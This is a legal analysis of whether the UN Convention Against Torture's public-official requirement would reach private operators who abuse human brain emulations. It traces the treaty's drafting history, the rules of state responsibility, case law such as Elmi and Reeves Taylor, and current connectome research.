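# The public-official requirement in the Convention Against Torture and private operators of emulation servers

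## The Convention's definition of torture and the case of an emulation server

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* in 1984, and the treaty came into force in 1987. The more than 170 states that have joined it undertake to prevent torture, make it a crime, investigate it and compensate its victims. Article 1 defines torture more narrowly than people usually do. Severe pain that one private person deliberately inflicts on another is not torture under the Convention unless a public official has some part in it.

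The restriction could matter a great deal for emulations, which do not yet exist. An emulation would be software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to have that person's mind, and some researchers hope to create one. If emulations prove possible, many will probably run on hardware that companies or individuals own or rent. The company or person in control of the hardware and software is the operator. If an operator abuses the emulated people on its machines, whether the Convention applies depends largely on what public officials did, knew or neglected to do.

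No court, treaty body or scholar appears to have applied the Convention to emulations, so any answer is an inference from law that diplomats and judges made with human victims in mind.

### The definition and the duties that go with it

Article 1 has four elements, one of which is the public-official requirement. The other three are severe pain or suffering, physical or mental; intent to inflict it; and a purpose. The article's examples of purposes are getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing, and any reason based on discrimination. The list is open, since it is introduced with the words "for such purposes as".

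Under the fourth element, pain counts as torture only when "a public official or other person acting in an official capacity" inflicts it, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it. A person acts in an official capacity when they act as a public authority or exercise its functions, whether or not the state employs them. An official acquiesces by failing to act against abuse by others, but lawyers disagree about what the official must know and fail to do. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, notes that people consider the definition limited in some respects because it leaves out torture that involves no agent of the state. Article 1 also excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions.

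The other articles that matter here attach duties to this definition:

- Article 2 requires each state to take effective legislative, administrative, judicial or other measures to prevent torture in any territory under its jurisdiction, and allows no exception for war or emergency.
- Article 4 requires the state to make torture a crime, along with attempts and complicity, and to set penalties that reflect its gravity.
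- Article 12 requires a prompt and impartial investigation wherever there is reasonable ground to believe that torture has taken place, with or without a complaint.
- Article 13 gives anyone who alleges torture the right to complain and to have the authorities examine the case, and requires the state to protect complainants and witnesses from reprisals.
- Article 14 requires the state to ensure that victims get redress, including an enforceable right to compensation and the means of rehabilitation.
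- Article 16 requires the state to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture.

Article 16 helps victims who cannot meet the definition of torture in Article 1 because their pain was less severe or because nobody can prove a forbidden purpose. But it repeats the public-official requirement, so it does not help a victim whose only difficulty is that the abuser was a private person.

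The United Nations' *Committee Against Torture*, a body of ten independent experts, monitors how states carry out the Convention. It examines states' reports, decides individual complaints against states that have accepted that procedure, and publishes general comments, which explain how it reads the treaty. General comments carry weight but do not bind states as the treaty does. *General Comment No. 2* (2007), on the duty to prevent torture, matters most for private abuse. In it, the Committee insists that intent and purpose are objective questions to be answered from the circumstances, so a guard's private motives for a beating do not settle whether it was torture.

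Three courts have also shaped the law on what states owe to people abused by private parties. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights rules on violations of the American Convention on Human Rights by states that have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, decides disputes between states. The two regional courts apply their own treaties, so their judgments can help interpret the UN Convention but cannot settle what it means.

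### Two routes to state responsibility

The Convention "imposes obligations on States Parties and not on individuals", as the Committee Against Torture puts it. A private abuser may go to prison under national law, but only a state can breach the treaty. Abuse by a private person therefore involves a breach only if there is a legal basis for holding a state responsible.

The general rules come from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The Commission kept these rules separate from the obligations themselves, so the articles help to determine whose conduct is in question,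 but what the state promised has to be found in a treaty such as the Convention.

One route is attribution, which treats a private person's conduct in law as the state's own. The Committee Against Torture holds a state responsible for its officials and for agents, private contractors and others who act on its behalf or under its direction or control. If such a contractor tortures someone, the state is responsible for the torture itself, much as if a police officer had done it, even if the ministry chose the contractor carefully.

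The other route is to treat the abuse as the act of a private person and focus on the state's own failure to prevent it. Police officers, prosecutors, regulators and legislators all belong to the state, so their omissions are readily attributable to it. The dispute is then over whether the state had a duty to protect this person (a "positive obligation") and whether it fell short. The usual standard is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by private parties. A state that took those steps is not in breach merely because the abuse happened anyway.

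The official clause complicates this second kind of claim. Article 2 obliges states to prevent torture, but under Article 1 private abuse is not torture unless an official at least acquiesces in it. The official's inaction therefore both brings the abuse within the definition and constitutes the state's breach. On a strict reading, if no official acquiesced, there was no torture for the state to prevent. A more generous reading treats a serious enough lack of diligence as acquiescence. Much of the law on private abusers depends on which reading is adopted, and the choice matters more for emulations than for human beings because officials may have very little idea of what happens inside a private server.

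### What an emulation is, and how far the research has got

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014), quoted in *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022), describes brain emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it would have essentially the same internal causal structure as the original.

An emulation differs from an imitation in its causal structure. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would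 most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there was none.

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and recordings of how its neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring maps existed only for small animals. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual synapses was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

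The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are large and hard to trace.

Researchers have run models with roughly as many neurons as a human brain. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, mention a supercomputer model of the cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, which ran some 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. Zanichelli and colleagues class human-scale runs as feasibility tests. These runs show that computers can handle the size of the problem, but they do not reproduce any person's brain.

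The most visible progress in 2026 was on the fruit fly. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and within days hobbyists had connected it to video games. One Reddit user worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and replied that "we have not uploaded flies". The map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but omits the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers have to guess or fit these. In several of the demonstrations, most of the performance came from added training.

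More careful work is under way. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), published in China Science Daily in November, describes a model that links each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that drive it. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to turn, activity in a group of its neurons was similar to that seen in living flies making similar movements.

But lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes a deliberately absurd experiment that joined a roundworm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The hybrid walked very realistically but was biologically meaningless. An inspector who watched only a program's behavior would likewise struggle to tell an emulation from an imitation.

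Work on human brains uses other methods. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The scans will measure blood oxygenation and flow, and cannot pick out single neurons. Even if the project succeeds, the result will probably be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, not the mind of any one volunteer.

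Bradley and Saad conclude that detailed human emulations "may not be feasible for decades, if ever". They add that AI could speed up the research considerably, so the date is very uncertain in both directions.

### The operator's power

Sandberg pointed out that anyone with access to the system could erase or change the software and data that make up an emulated person's mind. The emulation's survival would depend on hardware it might not control, and someone could copy it illicitly without its knowledge.

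Chomanski compares this dependence to that of a very small child, except that the emulation would have an adult's abilities and could remain dependent for its whole existence. Chomanski adapts an account of vulnerability on which a person is more vulnerable when fewer independent people can supply what that person needs, and when those people are freer to withhold it. An emulation on a company's server may have only one supplier, with nothing to limit that supplier's discretion.

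Human prisoners are vulnerable too, but abuse can leave marks on their bodies, and fellow inmates may talk about it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that digital minds could suffer imprisonment or severe mistreatment "helplessly and invisibly" within a computer. An operator could also restore an emulation from a copy saved before the abuse, which would not remember it. Victims can use the right to complain under Article 13 only if they know what happened and can reach somebody to tell, and an operator could prevent both.

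The creators of emulations would have an obvious commercial motive to run them in large numbers. Bradley and Saad observe that emulations would take vastly more computing power to develop than to run and would be easy to copy, so their creators could profit by selling cheap labour at scale.

### The server case

Suppose a company runs 10,000 emulations on its servers and sells their work. One emulation stops working, and a technician inflicts severe pain on it to force it to resume.

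The case assumes that the emulation counts as a victim under Article 1 and that the pain meets the definition's requirements of severity, intent and purpose. These are large assumptions, but they leave only the public-official requirement unsettled. The case has five versions, each with a different connection between the abuse and a state that has joined the Convention.

- Version A: the company holds the emulations for a prison service. The technician works for the company, but the reason the emulations are on its servers at all is that the state put them there.
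- Version B: the company is an ordinary business with no public role. One of its employees has told the police what the technician is doing, and the police have done nothing.
- Version C: nobody has reported anything. The state has no criminal offence that covers the abuse of an emulation, and no licensing rule for companies that run them, so a police officer who did hear of it might have no law to enforce.
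- Version D: a statute makes emulations property. When a copy escapes from the company's servers, the courts order its return, as they would with stolen goods.
- Version E: the hardware is in one state, the company in another, and the customer who buys the work in a third. Each government can point to the other two, and before anyone can ask whether a state did enough, they have to work out which state had the duty to act.

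## Why the definition requires a public official

The UN's definition of torture required the involvement of a public official before the Convention existed. In the early 1970s Amnesty International campaigned against the use of torture by repressive governments, and the UN General Assembly responded with the *Declaration on the Protection of All Persons from Being Subjected to Torture* (1975). Under Article 1, severe pain is torture only if a public official inflicts it or instigates someone else to inflict it. This excludes a private person who inflicts such pain on their own initiative and an official who merely looks on.

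The Declaration was not binding. In December 1977 the General Assembly asked the Commission on Human Rights, then the UN's main human rights forum, to draft a binding treaty on the same principles. A working group of delegates met from 1978 to 1984 to draft it.

### Two drafts and a compromise

The delegates started with two drafts, which the International Commission of Jurists (1980), a non-governmental organisation of lawyers, later printed. Sweden wrote one and copied the Declaration's definition. It likewise limited the rights to complain and to receive compensation to people who suffered at the hands or at the instigation of public officials.

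The other draft, from the International Association of Penal Law, a scholarly society of criminal lawyers, was broader. It added conduct "for which a public official is responsible", and made officials responsible if they knew or reasonably believed that torture was going on, had the power to act, and failed to take appropriate measures. If a police chief knows what the technician in the server case is doing and ignores it, the technician's act is torture under this draft but not under the Swedish one.

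The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Question of the Human Rights of All Persons Subjected to Any Form* (1978) summarises comments from fourteen governments. France objected to making the definition depend on who the torturer was, arguing that this would give states a way to evade their commitments. It said torture should be condemned in itself, so the treaty should define the act and prohibit it "regardless of the identity" of the torturer.

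The United States gave two reasons for keeping the public-official requirement. The first was that it would reassure governments that feared international criminal law was encroaching on domestic affairs. The second was that a treaty is unnecessary where no official is involved, because national authorities will very probably catch and punish the torturer.

But the United States also thought "instigation" too narrow. It proposed "consent or acquiescence", so that officials would have "a clear duty to act to prevent torture", and it spelled out the duty in a separate article. Under that article, an official who could act but took no appropriate measures would commit the offence of torture, even if the official only "should have" known what was happening. This was stricter than the penal lawyers' test of knowledge or reasonable belief. The difference would be large for a server, because a regulator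 who never inspects a data centre may have no beliefs about what happens inside it, but a prosecutor could still argue that the regulator should have known.

The UN Commission on Human Rights' working group discussed the definition in February 1979. Its *Report of the Working Group on a Draft Convention against Torture* (1979) records the disagreement without naming countries. Some delegates wanted the treaty to apply to everyone under a state's jurisdiction, since people other than officials also torture. Others answered that "existing or future national law" should deal with private torture, and that international action was mainly for cases where national action was least likely.

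The International Commission of Jurists proposed a compromise. Its text defined torture as an act that any person could commit, but a separate paragraph limited the Convention to torture in which an official had a part, so the treaty would not have covered torture by a purely private abuser. Sweden instead proposed a single definition that required an official's involvement, and added the phrase "other person acting in an official capacity", which resembled a suggestion from Austria. The group adopted this by consensus, together with a clause, now Article 1(2), that preserves any treaty or national law of wider application. The wording about officials was unchanged when the UN Commission on Human Rights (1982) returned to the draft three years later, and it remains in the Convention today.

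Neither of the revised drafts, from Sweden and the International Commission of Jurists, included the American article on officials who should have known about torture, and the records do not explain why. *Obscured by “Willful Blindness”* (Bauer, 2021), a study of how US asylum law treats torture by private persons, suggests that the delegates may have found the article redundant because Article 2 already required states to take effective measures against torture. On that account, "acquiescence" still includes that duty. It is also plausible that delegates objected to the article because it would have treated a merely negligent police chief as a torturer. The records fit both explanations, so the omission is weak evidence on how much an official must know, a question that later divided courts.

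Bauer also argues against the strict reading, on which a state need not prevent abuse in which no official acquiesced. Each time the 1975 Declaration mentioned torture, it either wrote "acts of torture as defined in article 1" or mentioned the official again. The first Swedish draft kept most of these qualifiers, but the revised draft dropped them, and the Convention now has plain "acts of torture" in the articles on prevention, criminal law, investigation and redress. Bauer argues from this change that the phrase can refer to the conduct alone, meaning severe pain, intent and purpose, while the words about officials only determine when the state is responsible for it.

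If that is right, most of the difficulty about private operators is resolved, because a state would have to prevent, criminalise and investigate what the technician does even if no official knew about it. The Committee Against Torture has sometimes criticised states as though it read the treaty this way. In 2004, for example, it faulted Cameroon for having no law against female genital mutilation.

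But that is a lot to infer from a deletion. Article 1 includes the official's involvement in its definition of torture, and "acts of torture" most naturally means acts that meet that definition. The 1979 report of the UN Commission on Human Rights mentions no plan to extend the duties to private torture. Several delegates thought Sweden's original Article 2 was already too broad, and one pointed out that a state can take measures against torture but cannot guarantee that it will never occur. The international lawyer Paola Gaeta, whom Bauer cites as an opponent, argues that the Convention requires states to criminalise only torture with official involvement, because anything more would intrude too far on domestic criminal law.

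### The argument for leaving private torturers to national law

The standard account of the delegates' reasoning comes from Herman Burgers and Hans Danelius, a Dutch and a Swedish diplomat who played central parts in the drafting and published a handbook on the Convention in 1988. In the passage that Bauer quotes, they report that many states saw the treaty as protection against acts that the authorities commit or at least tolerate. Against private torturers, the state could "normally be expected" to use its own criminal law. With the intermediate steps filled in from the American comments and the working group's report, the argument goes like this:

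1. If a private person tortures someone, the state will normally prosecute and punish the torturer under its ordinary criminal law.
2. If an official tortures someone, or lets it happen, the state often will not, because it would have to act against its own people.
3. States need an international treaty only where national law is unlikely to do the job.
4. So the treaty should cover torture for which officials bear some responsibility, and leave the rest to national law.

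Bauer points out that the working group's report shows more support for covering private torturers than Burgers and Danelius suggest. They make France sound almost alone in rejecting the public-official requirement.

The American argument about reassuring governments does not depend on step 1. A government that dislikes international supervision of its criminal law will dislike it whether or not its courts work well. So even if step 1 is false for some group of victims, the delegates still had a motive for drafting the clause as they did.

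Rhonda Copelon, an American law professor, challenged step 1 in a 1994 article on domestic violence. As Bauer summarises her objection, nobody can expect a legal system to deal with private torturers if it has no sanctions for what they do or hardly enforces the ones it has. The state is then partly responsible for their impunity.

As Copelon (2003) recounts in *International Human Rights Dimensions of Intimate Violence*, defenders of the traditional view replied that human rights law should concentrate on states because a state can do more harm than an individual and its victims have no recourse. Copelon disputed both points, arguing that a batterer can do harm as grave as any official's and that a woman whom the authorities refuse to help has no recourse either. Such a woman lives under what the legal scholar Celina Romany called a "parallel state", with the batterer as its ruler. On this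 view, a state that does nothing to prevent private abuse is not neutral, because its inaction empowers the abuser.

All of this applies even more strongly to emulations. In many countries, assault law covered the women Copelon had in mind, at least on paper. Emulations might lack even that protection, as in version C of the server case. Criminal codes protect persons, a term legislators have so far used to mean human beings, and they define many violent offences by what happens to a body. The only offence left might be damage to property, and the property belongs to the technician's employer. Step 1 would then be false for every emulation in the country, however honest and energetic the police were. Step 3 would even support covering private operators, because national action would be very unlikely.

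A good reply is that under Article 1 the question is whether a public official consented to the pain or acquiesced in it, and a gap in the criminal code is not an official's act. The legislators who wrote the code may never have heard of emulations, and it is a stretch to say that people acquiesced in something they had never considered. The Convention's drafters knew that national laws might have gaps, because France had raised the problem in writing. By saying "future", the delegates who preferred to leave private torture to "existing or future national law" conceded that some countries did not yet have the laws they needed. They accepted the gaps, and in Article 1(2) they left other treaties and national legislatures free to fill them.

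The reply seems right against anyone who would ignore the requirement because the reason for it fails. It works less well against Copelon's argument that a state shares responsibility when its authorities leave abuse unpunished. Under the usual rules of interpretation, a treaty's purpose helps to determine the meaning of an unclear term, and "acquiescence" is unclear. Bauer notes that it can mean tacit approval or just the lack of any serious effort to stop something. Burgers and Danelius themselves called the final wording "rather wide" and thought it covered situations in which the authorities' responsibility is "somehow engaged".

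They also wrote that the state could *normally* be expected to act, which suggests they thought of failures as exceptions. A country where a company may lawfully torture any of the 10,000 people on its servers is very different from what they had in mind. If the government knows about the practice and declines to legislate, its position is fairly close to that of an official who tolerates torture. The comparison is much harder to make if the government doesn't know.

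### Definitions of torture that need no official

Several definitions of torture outside the Convention do not mention officials. They would change an abusive operator's legal position to very different degrees.

The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), the UN's general treaty on civil liberties, prohibits torture in Article 7 without defining it. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant and is separate from the Committee Against Torture, concluded in its General Comment No. 20 (1992) that states must protect everyone from treatment the article prohibits, including when it is inflicted by people acting "in a private capacity". Bauer points out that the Human Rights Committee had taken a similar view by 1982, two years before the General Assembly adopted the Convention Against Torture.

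On this reading, a lawyer for the abused emulation could argue that the state had failed to protect it, for instance by having no law against what the technician did. The lawyer would not need to show that an official had acquiesced. As under the Convention, the company would have no obligations, and a state that had taken reasonable steps would have a defence.

Article 7 of the Covenant also prohibits medical or scientific experiments on people who have not freely consented, which could matter a great deal to emulations that a company keeps for research. According to the UN Commission on Human Rights, Switzerland similarly proposed that the Convention Against Torture define torture to include experiments that a person's health does not justify and that serve no therapeutic purpose. The proposal is not in the final definition.

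A regional treaty, the *Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture* (1985), has a definition that would suit emulations better than the UN's. Article 2 does not mention officials, and it counts as torture any method intended to obliterate a victim's personality or diminish their mental capacities, even if it causes no pain. An operator who edited an emulation's mind to make it docile might well meet this definition, whereas the UN definition requires severe pain or suffering. Bauer reads the treaty as obliging states to prevent and punish torture by private parties. However, Article 3 limits guilt to public servants, including those who could have prevented torture and did not, and people who act at the instigation of public servants. A technician who acted alone would not be guilty under Article 3. The state's duty of prevention may therefore extend to the server even though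 the technician has not committed the treaty's crime.

International criminal law applies to individuals, so the technician or the company's executives could be personally liable. In the *Kunarac* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Bosnian Serb fighters who had raped and enslaved Muslim women, some of them in private homes. According to a former legal adviser to the tribunal's prosecutor, quoted in Gaer's *Rape as a Form of Torture*, the trial judges decided in 2001 that torture under humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does not require an official to take part, consent or acquiesce. The appeals judges upheld the convictions in 2002.

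Under this precedent, someone who tortured emulations as part of a war could be convicted even if no official was involved. The precedent is little help in peacetime because the tribunal was applying the law of war. The appeals judges also limited their ruling to the guilt of individuals outside the framework of the Convention, so the definition that binds states still requires a public official.

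The *Rome Statute* (1998), which created the International Criminal Court, applies in peacetime as well as in war. Its Article 7 lists torture among the crimes against humanity and requires neither a public official nor a particular purpose. The victim must be in the custody or under the control of the accused, and an emulation on a company's server clearly would be. But Article 7 covers only acts that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, in line with the policy of a state or an organisation, so it would not cover one technician who hurts one emulation.

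A company that tortured thousands of emulations as a matter of policy might meet the International Criminal Court's definition of crimes against humanity, if judges accepted that emulations can be a civilian population and that a company can be the right kind of organisation. The court's judges disagreed about what counts as an organisation in 2010, when they authorised an investigation into violence in Kenya. The majority asked whether a group was capable of acts that infringe basic human values, while a dissenting judge thought it needed some of the characteristics of a state. A business could pass the majority's test much more easily. The court could still try only the people who ran the company, because it has no jurisdiction over companies.

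A future treaty on crimes against humanity may close part of that gap. The International Law Commission completed draft articles for the treaty in 2019. They repeat the Rome Statute's definition of torture and would require states to prevent crimes against humanity and punish them in national courts. They also provide for company liability, but only where appropriate and subject to each state's own law. In December 2024 the General Assembly scheduled preparatory sessions for 2026 and 2027 and a negotiating conference for 2028 and 2029. Governments may still change the text, and the treaty is unlikely to take effect before 2030.

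National legislatures can act sooner, and some already treat torture as a crime that anyone can commit. Tetlow, in *Criminalizing "Private" Torture*, argues for prosecuting domestic violence under general torture statutes. California and Michigan have torture offences that apply to private persons. California's requires "great bodily injury", which rules out a victim with no body. Michigan's also covers severe mental suffering when the victim is in the offender's custody or physical control, but only if the suffering is a visible and substantial change in mental functioning that results from one of a few listed causes. These include procedures calculated to disrupt the senses or the personality, so a prosecutor might be able to use the statute against an operator who tampered with an emulation's software.

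The Australian state of Queensland has a simpler offence. Section 320A of its Criminal Code makes it a crime to intentionally inflict severe pain or suffering on a person, even if the pain is only mental or emotional and does not last. A prosecutor would not have to prove an official's involvement, a purpose or a physical injury. The technician's best defence would be that an emulation is not a "person", and Queensland's parliament could remove that defence by amending the code.

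## When a private operator acts in an official capacity

Queensland's offence applies to anyone, but under the Convention the technician's role matters. Article 1 covers public officials and any "other person acting in an official capacity", so if the technician was acting in that capacity, nobody has to prove that a police officer or a minister knew about the pain. During the drafting, Britain suggested "any other agent of the State", according to the UK Supreme Court's *R v Reeves Taylor* (2019). West Germany wanted to include people who hold power comparable to a government's without any appointment. The delegates adopted neither wording and left "official capacity" undefined.

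A private company could count as acting in an official capacity in three ways. The state might give it a public function, such as running a prison, the state might direct what it does, or the company might govern people independently of the state, as some rebel groups do.

The rules of attribution help when a state delegates power to a private operator or directs its conduct, but they determine whether the state itself committed an act, not whether the act was torture under Article 1. A rebel commander who runs a province may be a torturer under that definition even though the government he is fighting is not responsible for what he does. The UK Supreme Court kept the two questions separate because a treaty that obliges states to punish a crime can define that crime to include acts that are not the state's own.

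### Delegated state functions

Private prisons are the clearest case. In paragraph 17 of General Comment No. 2, the Committee Against Torture considers staff of privately owned or privately run detention centres to be acting in an official capacity, because they are responsible for carrying out a state function. Officials still have their own duty to monitor these centres after hiring a company to run them. Paragraph 15, which holds states responsible for private contractors, also mentions people who act "under colour of law". In the United States, acting under colour of law traditionally means using power that a person has only because state law granted it.

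Article 5 of the articles on state responsibility, in the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001), leads to the same result by a slightly different test. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the law of that state empowers the company "to exercise elements of the governmental authority" and the company is acting in that capacity at the time. The Commission's commentary gives the example of security firms that supply prison guards and so have powers of detention and discipline. It also says that if a railway company has some police powers, the state is responsible for how the company uses them, but not for its ticket sales.

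There is little dispute that "official capacity" covers people who carry out public functions the state has outsourced. Even Lord Reed, who dissented in *Reeves Taylor* because he read the phrase more narrowly than his colleagues, accepted this.

In version A of the server case, the company holds the emulations for a prison service. The technician is in nearly the same position as a guard in a private prison, and can hurt the prisoner only because the state delivered the prisoner to the company. If an emulation can be a victim, this is torture by a person acting in an official capacity, and the state is responsible for it as its own act, even if no official ever looked inside the server.

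Violence committed in an official capacity would still be attributable to the state if the government's contract prohibited it. Under Article 7 of the Commission's articles, a person's conduct in that capacity remains the state's even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

A better reply is that the technician wanted to get some work finished, which sounds more like selling tickets than guarding prisoners. But this commercial aim probably makes no difference, because the technician used a jailer's power over a prisoner to get the work done. It would make a difference if the victim belonged to an ordinary commercial workforce that the company also ran on the same machines, because the company's contract with the prison service would not turn everything else it did into an act of state.

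Private cruelty is harder to classify. In 1986 Peter Kooijmans, the UN's special rapporteur on torture, wrote that the state should not be responsible even when particular security officials act on sadistic tendencies, since such acts would usually be ordinary crimes. The Committee insists that purpose is an objective question, which suggests that the state would be responsible, at least when a technician torments prisoners on shift and uses discipline as the excuse. A technician who takes a copy home and torments it there for fun is much closer to an ordinary criminal. The prison job gave the technician access to the copy, but he or she is no longer holding it for the prison service.

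The prison company may also rent its computers from another firm, whose employees could then pause, copy or alter a prisoner. It is unclear whether the state has delegated anything to this firm, which formally supplies only processors and storage, much as a landlord supplies a building. Unlike a landlord, though, the firm can alter an inmate's mind, so a court that looked at who really had custody might include it.

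The state could be responsible even if a court did not find that the operator acted in an official capacity. Under General Comment No. 2, a state that sends a person into the custody or control of an institution is responsible for the transfer if the institution is known to have engaged in torture or lacks adequate safeguards. This rule would probably cover a prison service that let its contractor put prisoners on an unsecured server.

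### A customer, a shareholder and a police request

Suppose instead that no prison service is involved and a tax office only buys the emulations' work. Buying a service does not give the seller public authority, so Article 5 does not apply. Article 8 could still apply. It treats a private person's conduct as the state's if that person is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

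The leading case on control concerns the contras, an armed movement that fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s with money and other support from the United States. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that heavy subsidies, and the contras' great dependence on them, did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

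In the *Tadić* case, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal later objected that the threshold need not always be so high. They required "overall control", which meant that a state had to do more than finance and equip a group. It also had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations. The International Law Commission played down the conflict because the tribunal was deciding individual guilt and which rules of war applied, rather than a state's responsibility.

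A customer would not meet either standard. Even if the tax office bought nine tenths of the company's output and the company would go bankrupt without it, that dependence would not amount to control. The result would change if tax officials ran the shifts and told the technician to punish slow workers. The case is harder if officials set targets that they know the company can meet only by inflicting pain. They have not told anyone to inflict it, so the answer depends on whether they acquiesced.

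According to the Commission's commentary, the test under Article 5 is whether the law has given the company public powers, and the state's share in the company's capital is not decisive. The technician would therefore not become an official just because a finance ministry held 60 percent of the server company and collected its dividends. If the ministry used its votes to impose a regime of painful punishments, Article 8 would probably apply, because the state would have directed the abuse.

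States are still expected to supervise companies they own more closely than other companies. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, states should take "additional" steps to protect people from abuse by companies they own or control. A report to the UN Human Rights Council on state-owned companies cites this principle but acknowledges that it does not specify those steps.

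A request from the police is more dangerous. Getting information is the first purpose of torture that Article 1 lists, and investigators would be tempted to get it from a suspect they can copy. The company could run a copy, question it under torture and delete it without the original ever finding out.

If a detective tells the technician to hurt the copy until it talks, the detective has instigated torture. Article 8 also attributes the technician's conduct to the state, even though the technician is a private employee. In their handbook on the Convention, the diplomats Herman Burgers and Hans Danelius mention a nearly identical case, in which the authorities hire an outsider to help gather information.

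The detective might instead ask only for answers and let the technician choose the method. Article 7, the rule about exceeding one's authority, applies to state organs and to people whom the law has given public powers. It does not mention people who merely follow the state's instructions, so a government could argue that it is not responsible because the technician went beyond the request. Under the commentary on Article 8, the state is responsible for conduct that was an integral part of an operation it directed, but not for conduct that was only incidental to the operation. Hurting the copy to get the answers seems integral to the questioning. The Committee Against Torture would probably agree, because it extends the duty to prevent torture to everyone who acts "in conjunction with, or at the behest of" the state.

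The state's connection is weakest if the company tortures the copy on its own initiative and then offers the police what it has learned. Under Article 11 of the Commission's articles, a state can become responsible for private conduct after the fact, but only if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Reading a transcript falls well short of that. A detective who asks for another transcript, knowing how the company got the last one, is much closer to instigating the next interrogation.

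### Armed groups that govern territory

Most of the law about people who govern without a state's permission comes from civil wars. The UN Committee Against Torture's *Communication No. 120/1998* (1999), known as *Elmi v Australia*, concerned Sadiq Shek Elmi, a goldsmith from Mogadishu whose father was an elder of the small Shikal clan. By Elmi's account, his father refused to give money or one of his sons to the militia of the powerful Hawiye clan, and the militia shot him in front of his shop. Elmi reached Australia in 1997 and failed to get asylum. When guards took him to the airport a year later, he refused to board and the captain would not take him.

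Article 3 of the Convention prohibits states from sending anyone to a country where they would be in danger of torture. Australia argued that the article could not apply because Somali militiamen were not officials. Elmi's lawyers replied that the clans had their own laws, law enforcement, and education, health and tax systems in the regions they held.

The Committee sided with Elmi. Somalia had been without a central government for years, some factions in Mogadishu had set up "quasi-governmental institutions", and the international community negotiated with them. In practice, these factions exercised powers comparable to those of a legitimate government, so their members could count as persons acting in an official capacity. The Committee added that the Hawiye controlled the part of the city where Elmi would probably live and provided some public services there.

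Three years later, the UN Committee Against Torture rejected a similar claim in *H.M.H.I. (name withheld) v. Australia* (2002). The complainant was another Somali, whose uncle had been a minister before the civil war. By 2002 Somalia had a Transitional National Government. The Committee held that *Elmi* applied only in the exceptional situation where state authority was "wholly lacking". It decided that Somalia was no longer in that situation, though it admitted some doubt about how far the new government's authority reached. It also found that the man had not shown he was personally at risk, which alone would have defeated his claim.

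The Committee soon departed from this position. In 2003, in a case about the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, it accepted that the Convention could apply if a non-governmental group occupied territory and exercised quasi-governmental authority over it, even though Sri Lanka still had a government.

The UK Supreme Court had to choose between these positions in *Reeves Taylor*. British prosecutors had charged a woman with committing torture in Liberia in 1990, when a rebel army, the National Patriotic Front of Liberia, was trying to overthrow the president. She denied the charges and argued that only people acting for a state can act in an official capacity. The court rejected this argument by four to one. Lord Lloyd-Jones wrote for the majority that Article 1 contrasts official conduct with purely private conduct, and that rebels who govern a population act in an official capacity. He found the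 Committee's reasoning in *H.M.H.I.* "unconvincing" because whether such groups can act officially does not depend on whether a central government also exists.

Under the majority's test, a person acts in an official capacity when acting for a body that controls territory and exercises the functions there that governments normally exercise over civilians. The act must take place in that territory and must not be purely private. Claiming to govern is not enough, and neither is military control alone.

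The judges took as their model an earlier English case against Faryadi Zardad, an Afghan commander who was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Zardad's faction ran the prisons in its area and was the only law enforcement there. He settled disputes, and aid agencies complained to him when checkpoints held up their equipment. In Liberia, by contrast, the prosecution's own expert said that the rebels passed through many towns without leaving anyone to administer them. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial judge to reconsider in light of that evidence, and the judge dismissed the charges in December 2019.

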